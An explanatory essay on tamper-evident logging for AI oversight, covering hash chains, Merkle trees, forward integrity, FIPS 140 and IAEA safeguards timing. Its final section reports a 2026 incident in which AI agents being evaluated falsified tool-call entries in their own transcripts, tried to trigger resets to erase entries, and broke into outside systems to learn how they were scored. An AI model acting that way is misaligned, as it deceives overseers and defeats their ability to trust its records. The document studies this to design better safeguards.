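# Tamper Evidence and Tamper Resistance in AI Oversight

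## What the two goals mean and how a log is made tamper-evident

A tamper-resistant safeguard is hard to interfere with. A tamper-evident safeguard may be easy to interfere with, but the interference leaves a sign that a later inspection will find. Both ideas are much older than computers, and most real safeguards combine them.

The distinction matters for AI oversight because overseers seldom watch an AI system while it works and mostly rely on records. An overseer is anyone who must be able to trust those records, such as a developer's safety team, an outside auditor, a regulator or another state. Overseers read transcripts of test runs, which include the inputs, tool calls and results, and the chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it acts or answers. They may consult logs of what an AI agent did after its release, or a company's accounts of the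 computing power it used. They also depend on the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, staying unaltered and in the right hands. Tampering is the unauthorised alteration, deletion, forgery or copying of any of these records or of the weights. An outside attacker, an employee or the company itself could tamper with them, and for some records, so could the AI system whose conduct the record describes.

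### A safe, a seal and a key store that erases itself

Tamper resistance is a matter of degree. No safe, for example, keeps everyone out forever, so buyers compare safes by the skill, time and money a burglar would need. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards for federal agencies. According to its *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), the designer's main goal is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

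A numbered plastic seal on an electricity meter can reveal tampering but barely hinders it. Anyone with cutters can get through it in a second, so it does nothing against a thief who doesn't mind being discovered. It deters a customer who will still live at the same address when the inspector calls, but only if the customer can't get a second seal with the same number, the electricity company recorded the number, and an inspector eventually checks the seal.

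Tamper response is an automatic reaction to tampering while it happens. For example, the key store inside a card payment terminal erases its secret keys when somebody opens the case. Anderson's *Security Engineering* traces the idea back to naval codebooks, weighted so they would sink when thrown overboard, and to Russian code pads printed on cellulose nitrate, which burned furiously once lit. Those measures relied on a person acting in time. Because enemies often captured keys by surprise, designers tried to automate the reaction.

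This kind of response destroys the asset to keep an intruder from getting it. That is reasonable for a key with a backup elsewhere, but it would usually be self-defeating for a log, since an attacker who wants the record gone would only need to trigger the response.

FIPS 140, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, grades physical protection using all three ideas. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that holds keys and uses them to encrypt or sign. The 2001 edition, FIPS 140-2, has four levels, and each includes the requirements of the level below.

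| Level | Physical protection added | Main property gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None in particular |
| 2 | Opaque coating or enclosure, with tamper-evident seals or pick-resistant locks on doors and covers | Evidence |
| 3 | Hard coating or strong enclosure; circuitry that erases the keys when a door or cover opens | Resistance, and response at the openings |
| 4 | A detection envelope around the whole module; protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature | Response to entry from any side |

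At Level 3, any ventilation slit needs something like a right-angled bend, so that nobody can slide a probe through it unnoticed. At Level 4, the envelope might be a flexible plastic sheet with a winding conductor that a drill would cut. The categories overlap more than the table suggests, because at Level 2 a manufacturer may fit a pick-resistant lock, which provides resistance, instead of a seal. NIST insists that "Tamper detection and tamper response are not substitutes for tamper evidence." One good reason is that sensors fail. If an intruder disables the erasing circuit, only the broken seal will show that anyone was there.

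A newer edition, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012 (Federal Register, 2019). Its security levels are much the same. According to a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature starts at Level 3, and Level 4 adds defences against deliberately induced faults. Government agencies are still moving to the new edition. Under the timetable of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, they could put modules with the older certificates into new systems only until 21 September 2026. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules in review for the newer standard and another 234 in laboratory testing.

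### Intact, complete and read

People who call a log "tamper-proof" tend to conflate three separate claims, which an office visitors' book can illustrate. The book is intact if nobody has torn out a page or altered a name since the visitor wrote it. It is complete if every visitor signed it, including anyone who came in by the loading dock. It is useful only if somebody reads it. A bound book with numbered pages is a good deal easier to keep intact, but the binding and numbering don't ensure that every visitor signs or that anybody reads it.

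The same holds for logs on computers. Cryptography can show that a record is intact, but it can do almost nothing to show that a log is complete, because no calculation over the entries will reveal an event that never produced one. It also doesn't make entries true, since a false entry can be kept intact like any other.

Reading the log is the step designers most easily forget. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, include it in their definition of tamper evidence. They argue that if the log's operator knows nobody will check a given entry, tampering with that entry will go undiscovered, so the log is not tamper-evident, whatever mathematics it uses. On this view, tamper evidence is a property of a log together with its auditors. The timing of audits also matters, since evidence found after the harm is done may be too late to act on.

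### Hashes and signatures

A hash function takes data of any length and produces a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a terabyte of transcripts. Changing a single comma in the input gives an unrecognisably different hash. Tamper-evident logs also rely on it being infeasible to work backwards from a hash to an unknown input, or to find two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, finding one by blind search is infeasible.

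Anyone can compute a hash because it involves no secret, and this limits the protection a hash gives on its own. If an archive stores a file and its hash side by side, a person who can change the file can also replace the hash with one that matches.

To make a digital signature, the signer hashes a document and combines the hash with a private key in a calculation that nobody can imitate without that key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. According to NIST, a signature shows who signed, shows that the data have not changed since, and stops the signer from later denying the signature. A message authentication code is faster, but it uses one secret key both to make a tag and to check it, so everyone who can check a tag can also forge one.

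A company that signs its own log can later rewrite the log and sign the new version, and both signatures will be valid. Only someone who kept the old version can detect the change.

### A chain of three entries

A hash chain links the entries of a log so that each depends on everything before it. The logging program hashes the first entry. It then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and the third entry together with the second hash:

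h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Suppose an AI agent's log has these entries: "10:00 task starts", "10:04 agent deletes backup" and "10:09 task ends". An attacker wants to change the second to "10:04 agent reads backup". The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Stored hash | Original log | Only the text of entry 2 changed | Text changed and chain recomputed |
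|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| h₂ | 40b9 | 40b9 (should now be 91fa) | 91fa |
| h₃ | e25d | e25d | 0d73 |

An auditor checks the log by recomputing its hashes. If the attacker changed only the second entry's text, the auditor computes 91fa for that entry, finds 40b9 in the file, and knows that something is wrong. If the attacker also replaces 40b9 with 91fa, the second entry passes, but the third fails because its stored hash was computed from 40b9 and the auditor's is computed from 91fa.

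The attacker can get around this by also recomputing h₃ and storing the new value, 0d73, so that every link fits. Nothing inside the file then distinguishes the forged log from an honest one. Even with a million entries, a computer can finish the job in seconds. An attacker with full control of the file can always rewrite it this way, although people sometimes describe hash chains as if the chaining itself prevented it.

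An auditor can detect the change if a copy of e25d is kept where the attacker can't alter it. The auditor recomputes the chain, gets 0d73, and sees that it doesn't match the copy. To pass this check, the attacker would need an altered history that ends in the same hash, which a good hash function makes infeasible to find.

The copy of the final hash covers only entries logged before it was made. With that hash alone, the auditor can tell that the history changed but not where. Hourly copies would narrow the change down to an hour. No hash can restore the original text, so recovering it requires that somebody kept the entry itself.

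### Merkle trees and short proofs

Chains are slow to check. To prove that the first entry belongs to a chain of about a million, the log's operator has to hand over every later entry, or at least a 32-byte hash of each. The hashes alone come to about 33.6 megabytes, which is tolerable for one check but not for an auditor's thousands of spot checks a day.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing in pairs. For a log of eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results two at a time to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. The root depends on all eight entries, just as the last hash of a chain does. To prove that entry 3 is present, the operator supplies the entry along with the hashes of entry 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of these three hashes in turn. If the final hash equals a root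 the auditor already trusts, entry 3 was in the tree.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A tree of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairing, and the proof needs one neighbouring hash from each level. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes, not counting the entry itself. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, a proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

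Proof that an entry is present does not show that two published roots belong to the same history. A dishonest operator could publish a root on Monday, discard some of Monday's entries, and publish a well-formed root for a different history on Tuesday. The auditor therefore also needs proof that the later log extends the earlier one. Crosby and Wallach show how to provide this using only a few hashes. Suppose Monday's root covers three events and Tuesday's covers seven. The operator sends five hashes: one for events 1 and 2 together, one each for events 3 and 4, one for events 5 and 6 together, and one for event 7. The auditor rebuilds Monday's root from the hashes covering events 1 to 3, leaving the later positions blank, and Tuesday's root from all five. If both match the published roots, the two logs have the same first three events, and the auditor has not had to see the events' contents.

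An operator might still show different histories to different auditors. To catch this, auditors must compare the roots they received, or the operator must publish each root where everyone sees the same value. Crosby and Wallach also require at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt. The computing load is a minor obstacle by comparison. Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing.

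### Forward integrity

This assumes that hashes reach somebody else promptly. If the logging machine has a fast and dependable connection to a trusted machine, it is simplest to send every entry as soon as it is created. Many machines lack such a connection or lose it when it matters most. Entries then accumulate locally, and an attacker who breaks in finds both the log and whatever key protects it.

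In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the property that a log needs in this situation, forward integrity: an attacker who seizes the machine, with every secret on it, still cannot alter earlier entries without detection. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gave a cheap way to get it. Leaving out their encryption of the entries, it runs like this:

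1. Before the log opens, the logging machine and a trusted machine agree on a secret key, A₁.
2. The logging machine writes entry 1, computes the chain hash h₁, and uses A₁ to make an authentication tag for h₁.
3. It hashes A₁ to get the next key, A₂, and permanently erases A₁.
4. Entry 2 gets a tag under A₂, which then gives way to A₃, and so on for as long as the log runs.

Suppose the attacker from the earlier example breaks in after the third entry, when the only key on the machine is A₄. The attacker can rewrite entry 2 and recompute the hashes, as before, but the new hashes need tags under A₂ and A₃. The machine no longer has those keys, and recovering them from A₄ would require reversing a hash function. The trusted machine has kept A₁ and can derive every later key from it, so it will find the bad tags when it next checks the log. However, if the break-in comes after the machine has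 written an entry but before it has replaced the key, the attacker can forge that one entry.

The guarantee covers only entries written before the break-in. After that, the attacker can make the machine write any entry with a valid tag. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, allow one exception, for systems in which a remote server or trusted hardware keeps refreshing the keys, but these systems rely on the outside help the scheme was meant to avoid.

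Events that never reach the log are a worse problem. Schneier and Kelsey hoped that most break-ins would trigger some sensor and leave a log entry that the attacker would want to remove. But they admit that an attacker who avoids the sensors may leave no entry, so a clean log does not prove that the machine was uncompromised on a given date. Such an attacker might also log a fake attack hours after the real one. An investigator would then misjudge the detection delay, which is the time between the misconduct and when someone able to respond learns of it.

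An intruder most wants to remove the latest entries, written just before the break-in succeeded, and Ma and Tsudik point out that the intruder can simply cut them off the end of the log. Every remaining entry still has a correct hash and a correct tag, so the trusted machine cannot detect the cut unless it has an expected entry count. Schneier and Kelsey had claimed that the trusted machine would detect deletions at its next contact. This is true if the log was formally closed, because the intruder cannot forge an earlier closing entry. It is also true if the intruder tries to continue writing from the cut, because the keys for those positions no longer exist. But a log that just stops looks much like one from a machine that crashed or had nothing to report. Requiring an entry every minute would reveal the gap, but it would also add a great many empty entries.

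The remedy in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* is to combine all the tags into one running tag and erase the separate ones. An intruder then finds only a single value covering the whole log and cannot work out what that value was ten entries earlier.

The same paper describes a subtler failure, caused by checking only the end of the log. In the 1998 scheme, an inspector can verify a log still on the machine by sending its last hash and last tag to the trusted machine. This is enough before a break-in, because the last hash depends on every earlier entry. After a break-in, the attacker holds the current key and can alter an old entry, recompute the hashes and make a valid tag for the final one. The tags in the middle are now wrong, but the inspector never sends them. The trusted machine detects the alteration only when it receives the whole log and tests each tag, which may be much later.

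### The part that needs protecting

Tamper evidence depends on some tamper resistance, because each of these designs needs something to be out of the attacker's reach. The chain needs a copy of its latest hash, and the Merkle tree needs published roots and an honest auditor. A signature needs a private key that has stayed private. Forward integrity needs the first key to be safe on another machine and the old keys to be erased, including from backups. Dates need a trustworthy clock, because hashes establish only the order of entries.

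This allows the core to be tiny. At full speed, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could take in 1.1 terabytes of log a week, which is too much data to keep under physical guard. But an overseer can print a 32-byte root in a newspaper or lodge it with a notary, and a signing key fits inside a Level 4 module. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest spreading the core over many ordinary machines that regularly write each other's latest hashes into their own logs. Each machine checks the other's timestamp before accepting it, so a forger would have to capture several machines to rewrite the past. I expect this to work best when the machines have different owners, since one administrator with access to all of them could undo it.

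The protection therefore depends largely on who holds the core. If an AI company keeps the log, the signing key and the only copy of the latest hash, its hash chain may protect the log against intruders and junior staff, but it gives very little assurance to a regulator who doubts the company itself. If the regulator receives the root every evening and periodically compares it with the log, the company can still rewrite today's entries, but changing earlier ones would create a mismatch that the regulator can find.

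## When detection comes early enough: the rule in nuclear safeguards

How much a regulator gains from finding an altered log entry depends on what happened between the alteration and its discovery. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem since 1962, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, made its first field inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and must let the agency check its nuclear material.

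The agency calls these checks safeguards, but an inspector cannot stop a government from taking plutonium out of its own store. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the system deters states "through the risk of early detection" and offers credible but not absolute assurance. It is tamper evidence on a national scale, so the agency had to work out how early detection needs to be.

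### How much material, and how fast

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency's estimate assumes that the state has already built the workshops, practised on substitute metals and finished all the non-nuclear parts. It excludes the time needed for transport and final assembly.

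A timeliness goal is the agency's target for how soon it should detect a sudden diversion. The table combines the current quantities and conversion times with the goals from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of it.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
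|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency now plans its checks state by state, and the 2022 edition no longer lists fixed goals. But the agency still uses the one-month figure. In July 2025 it reminded Iran of that figure in a letter about highly enriched uranium, according to an IAEA report (2025).

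Inspectors can't measure everything, so they also need a detection probability, the chance that their checks will reveal a diversion that has happened. In 2001 the agency worked with a high level of 90% and a low level of 20%, and it has since added a middle level of 50%. Its basic formula for the number of items to measure is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items in the store, β is the chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to collect a significant quantity. Take a store of 200 cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium. A thief needs eight cans. Inspectors must measure 6 cans for a 20% chance of finding an empty one, 17 for 50% and 51 for 90%.

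This assumes that a measurement always exposes a bad can. If the thief instead takes 40 grams from each of the 200 cans, every can in the sample is short, but by so little that a measurement may miss it. Inspectors therefore set aside part of the sample for slower, more precise measurements.

### Accounts, seals and cameras

Nuclear safeguards rely mainly on accounting. The plant's operator declares how much material came in, went out and remains, and inspectors compare those figures with their own measurements. At a plant that handles material in bulk, the books never balance exactly because every measurement has some error. The agency therefore checks whether the gap is larger than measurement error would explain.

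In a large plant, the accounting error alone can be as large as the amount of material needed for a bomb. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, gives the example of a pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, and the records of such plants are typically off by 0.5 to 1% of the plutonium that passes through. The error is therefore 4 to 8 kg of plutonium a year, and 8 kg is one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger.

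Seals and cameras save inspectors from having to measure the same material again. After measuring a container, inspectors seal it and may leave a camera running. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows no movement, the earlier measurement is still valid. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Like a stored hash, it can only show that nothing has changed since the first inspection, so any error in the original measurement remains.

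A broken seal doesn't prove theft, since a worker may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. The agency measures the material to find out whether any is missing. With an ordinary seal, the agency may not learn of a break until an inspector next visits. Some newer seals monitor a fibre-optic loop, record each opening and can report remotely, which can shorten that delay.

In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, Johnston (2001) judged most seals of the time highly vulnerable to quick and simple attacks. Specialists at Argonne National Laboratory studied 244 kinds of seal, about 19% of which played some role in nuclear safeguards (*Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*). One trained person with simple tools could defeat 90% of the 244 kinds in under three minutes, and all of them in under 44 minutes.

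Those times come from professionals attacking seals with no camera or guard watching them, and they don't show how well the IAEA's current seals would perform. Johnston also thought better designs and better use could make seals more effective. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, recommended tests in which specialists think like an adversary, and the IAEA now assesses equipment for vulnerabilities as part of approving it. Still, the findings are a good reason not to base a conclusion on a seal alone. Where material is hard to measure again, the agency normally applies two containment or surveillance measures.

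### The timing test

Detection is enough to prevent harm only if

detection delay + response time < time to irreversible harm

with both sides counted from the moment of the tampering. Response time includes confirming the finding, deciding what to do and doing it.

Suppose inspectors visit an enrichment plant every 30 days, and the state removes a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium just after they leave. If the next visit exposes the diversion and other governments then need 45 days to confirm the loss and force a halt, the state would be stopped 75 days after the removal. Converting the uranium for use in a weapon takes at least about 90 days, so inspections every 30 days are frequent enough, with about two weeks to spare. Annual inspections, which the 2001 goal allowed for this material, would not be.

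The result also depends on the detection probability. If each visit has only a 20% chance of finding the loss, the plan works one time in five, because only the first visit comes early enough. A discovery at the second visit, on day 60, would not lead to a halt until day 105.

If the state instead takes highly enriched uranium metal, detection and response still add up to 75 days, but conversion takes only 7 to 10. More inspections cannot fix this, because the 45-day response would come too late even if the agency noticed the theft within an hour. An overseer in this position has to respond much faster, lengthen the time needed to make a bomb (for example, by getting the state to keep no such metal), or physically prevent the theft.

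Cochran made essentially this criticism of the agency's own figures. A one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for metal, and both are far too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The agency's staff could hardly finish their report to its board in time. The short conversion time is also realistic, since Cochran estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

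Which harm is irreversible is debatable. A government can melt down a finished bomb part, so the first usable weapon could be treated as the irreversible harm instead, which would allow some more time for detection. In the second example, detection would still come too late unless assembly took about two months.

### When the threat of being caught is enough

Detection that comes too late to stop a violation can still discourage the next one. In its simplest form, the condition for deterrence is

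chance of being caught × penalty > gain from tampering

To deter tampering, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain if the chance of being caught is 20%, but only slightly larger than the gain if the chance is 90%. If the tamperer also forfeits the gain when caught, the penalty has to exceed four times the gain at 20% and one-ninth of the gain at 90%. The IAEA treats deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify, so these figures only show how the chance of being caught, the penalty and the gain trade off.

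Repeated checks help here, unlike in the timing test. Twelve independent checks, each with a 20% chance of detecting a lasting shortage, will expose it about 93% of the time. That may deter a cheat who expects to still be there to face punishment, but it would do little to stop one who needs only ten days.

The condition assumes that somebody will impose the penalty. If the chance of that is zero, the left side is zero, however good the detection. Iran's case since June 2025 comes close to this. The agency had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

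In a June IAEA statement (2026), Director General Rafael Grossi told the board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge at Iran's bombed sites. The unverified material there included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. If all of it is enriched to 60%, the highest level Iran had reached, it contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

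The agency knew at once that it had lost access, and reported this repeatedly. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Neither protests nor force had brought the inspectors back, and the bombing had itself interrupted their work.

Deterrence also weakens when investigators can tell that somebody tampered but not who. Safeguards largely avoid this problem by holding the state responsible for everything on its territory. The IAEA counts a lost seal, or one that somebody else removed, as an anomaly without having to identify who did it. A regulator could similarly hold an AI company responsible for any unexplained gap in its logs. The company would then have a strong reason to watch its own staff, but it might also be held responsible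 for an outsider's break-in.

Deterrence is poorly suited to an AI system that tampers with its own records, because it requires a tamperer who expects the penalty and cares about it. Developers can shut a system down or retrain it, but whether that prospect changes its behaviour depends on what it has learned to pursue, which they can't reliably determine. A system that expects its successor to replace it next month may have little to lose. Detection is still valuable because the developer can withdraw the system's access and try to correct the fault, powers that no inspector has over a state. The timing test is therefore a safer basis than deterrence for planning against AI tamperers. Penalties can still deter the company and its employees.

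### What carries over to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the fullest comparison, reviews the checks behind non-proliferation treaties, limits on US and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each type had no known major failures and had caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Undiscovered violations would not be in the record.

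Earlier, weaker safeguards did fail. For decades the IAEA concentrated on the facilities that states declared, so it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system greatly.

Baker is fairly optimistic about one narrow case, rules on training AI models with very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker concludes that negotiators would face problems no worse than those their nuclear predecessors managed, if engineers first develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and states first set up a limited inspection system whose powers could grow quickly. Starting with a limited system has precedent, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

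Another of Baker's lessons, which applies to almost any record, is that requiring detailed declarations helps even when the other side lies, because detailed lies are easier to check. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration.

Baker acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Governments also gave AI security a fairly low priority in 2023, so Baker expected them to accept only checks that were less costly and less intrusive than those for nuclear weapons, though that could change as the risks became more pressing.

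*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method can show that an AI system will cause harm before it does, and research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. This objection is serious for any treaty about what a model might do, but much weaker for the custody of records and weights, where comparing two hashes is at least as objective as weighing a can of plutonium.

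The right-hand side of the timing test is a harder gap to fill. The IAEA could estimate conversion times from metallurgy and from what Los Alamos did in 1945. Nobody has a comparable table for AI, and the times surely vary a great deal. A falsified test report may do no harm until the company releases the model months later, whereas an agent with access to a live network could do damage within minutes.

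## Evaluation transcripts altered by the agents being tested

In July 2026, AI agents falsified parts of their own test transcripts while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack software. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought.

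### The test and its judge

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks built from real security flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine. In each task, an agent receives a program, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack on a separate target. As proof, it submits a flag, a secret string that it should be able to read only by breaking in.

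*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to capture the correct flag through a specified flaw. A judge, which is another AI agent, reads the whole transcript and decides whether the attack used that flaw. Agents often get in some other way. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the specified flaw. On 58 transcripts that human experts had also labelled, one judge agreed with the experts every time and another agreed on 56. That comparison doesn't show how either judge would perform on a transcript that the tested agent had falsified.

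Some of the tasks are impossible because not every flaw can be turned into an attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not have a working attack for every task, which they would have needed to identify and remove the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40% of targets are impossible. In its incident report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), though some of these may just be very hard. These 198 tasks account for 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

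### Why the agents wanted different transcripts

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the later intrusion ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

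Within hours, agents on this message board had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. Submitting these flags would have earned them a perfect score, because OpenAI had not set up the judge described in the ExploitGym paper. The agents didn't know this. They had read the paper, and their instructions stated that they would fail if they used any route other than an attack, so they reasonably but wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts.

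The agents then spent most of their effort deceiving this imagined reader. METR and Redwood described "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions" in a statement to Fortune, reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 700 agents also broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

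An agent that wanted to pass needed its transcript to show a legitimate capture of the flag, which could never happen on an impossible task. If it had already seen the worked-out flag, the transcript showed that too. Agents in this position called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to look for the flag's first appearance and disqualify them. An agent could stage a capture by adding false entries, but to remove the poison it had to change an existing one. One poisoned agent gave others hundreds of assignments, more than 15% of which were to manipulate transcripts.

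The deterrence condition from nuclear safeguards helps explain why the prospect of a judge did not keep these agents honest. The penalty for being caught was a failed task. An agent with an impossible task would fail anyway if it followed the rules, so getting caught would leave it no worse off, however likely detection was. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have done more to keep the transcripts accurate than using a stricter judge.

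In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, when agents reasoned about altering transcripts, their target was always the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. These findings are mildly reassuring about the agents' motives, but people investigating an incident read the same transcripts, and a false entry misleads them just as much.

### What they altered, and how often

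The agents falsified tool calls, the entries that record a command and its result. Some entries show output that the command never produced, and others show commands that never ran. In one transcript, a command should have printed REAL and then paused, but the recorded result is SPOOFTEST with no pause.

On 9 July, most of the agents altering transcripts could only add false text before the genuine output. At least 30 transcripts had falsified entries by the end of that day. By the morning of 11 July, agents could replace the output entirely and run a different command from the one recorded.

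Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no agent that had falsified a long series of entries to achieve something further, such as a convincing fake attack.

Many more agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts than succeeded. At least 20% expressed clear interest. The investigators got this figure by having an AI model flag relevant passages, and they think the model applied the definition too narrowly. Some earlier estimates were around 50%, but those used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

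These percentages apply only to the transcripts OpenAI selected by searching for traces of the message board or the intrusion, so nearly all the transcripts come from agents that had found the board. Tens of thousands of agents ran in total. The rate among the others was probably lower, because the techniques spread through the board, but the investigators did not have those transcripts.

The small scale is also weak evidence of restraint. At about 01:30 on 12 July, when the most capable technique was less than a day old, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside ended their runs. Many agents therefore never submitted an answer, which is when a staged capture would have been useful to them.

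### How it came to light

The falsifications left plenty of traces in the agents' transcripts, including the earlier commands needed to prepare each one. The agents also discussed what they were doing in their chains of thought and didn't try to disguise this reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. The investigators aren't sure why. One possibility they raise is that the agents may not have learned to guard against a scorer reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on them.

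Failed experiments were another sign, since a botched attempt could disable an agent's tools or crash its environment. On the evening of 9 July, after several agents tried one risky variant on themselves, seven agents stopped within five minutes. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not confirm that the experiments were the cause, but a live monitor could have flagged the cluster the same evening.

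The outside investigators' first AI-assisted search for deception missed the tampering. They did not learn that agents had successfully falsified tool calls until their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, more than five weeks after the first cases. They then ran a search designed to find falsified calls. If OpenAI had been using transcripts like these to decide whether to release a model, it could easily have made the decision before anyone found the tampering.

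OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified output in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The claim may be true of the graders, which did not read transcripts in this test, and the monitors may have used some other record. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they finished theirs, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the scope of their work. They guess that a scorer reading transcripts would have used the kind they were given, which included the false entries.

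### Old entries and new entries

Each agent worked inside a container, a walled-off software environment with its own files. These included logs of the agent's actions, which the agent could edit or delete. Agents generally recognised that doing so would achieve little. One noted in its chain of thought that such a log was "Not source of truth", and it was right, because OpenAI recorded the real transcripts by a separate mechanism. A few poisoned agents deleted local records anyway, in case it helped, but the transcripts that the investigators read were unaffected.

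Resets were a more promising way to remove an old entry. Occasionally a container returned to an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of the agent's transcript and memory but not its posts on the message board. Agents put a lot of work into predicting resets and trying to trigger them. One attempt apparently ended the run of the agent that made it, and other agents then warned on the board against trying it again.

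Wijk and colleagues found no successful rewriting or deliberate erasure of past entries up to 13 July. They acknowledge that a successful reset could have removed the evidence that it happened, and they saw weak circumstantial signs that some resets resulted from agents' experiments with falsifying tool calls. They base their confidence mostly on the board, where agents repeatedly reported failing. After 13 July, agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, and the investigators cannot rule out that some then succeeded in rewriting or erasing entries.

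The agents could not reach the stored transcript, but they could falsify new entries. The recorder relied on a component within the agents' reach to report which command had run and what it returned, and it stored whatever it received, even if an agent had tampered with that component.

A hash chain would have helped only with the old entries. It would have accepted SPOOFTEST like any other result, and every later check would have correctly confirmed that the entry had not changed since the recorder wrote it.

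Protection against false new entries depends on where the recorder gets its information. Ideally, the recorder observes commands from outside anything the agent can modify. Where that isn't practical, an overseer can compare two records that the agent would have to falsify consistently. In ExploitGym, the target runs separately from the agent, so a log kept by the target could expose a staged capture by showing that the target never received the attack recorded in the transcript.

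Agents might also have tried to tamper with that second record. They were already trying to swap the targets for easier versions, and OpenAI confirmed that they placed a substitute in the store from which a new target might have loaded, though it found no evidence that any run used it. A second record therefore helps only if a single break-in doesn't give agents access to both.

### How complete the evidence is

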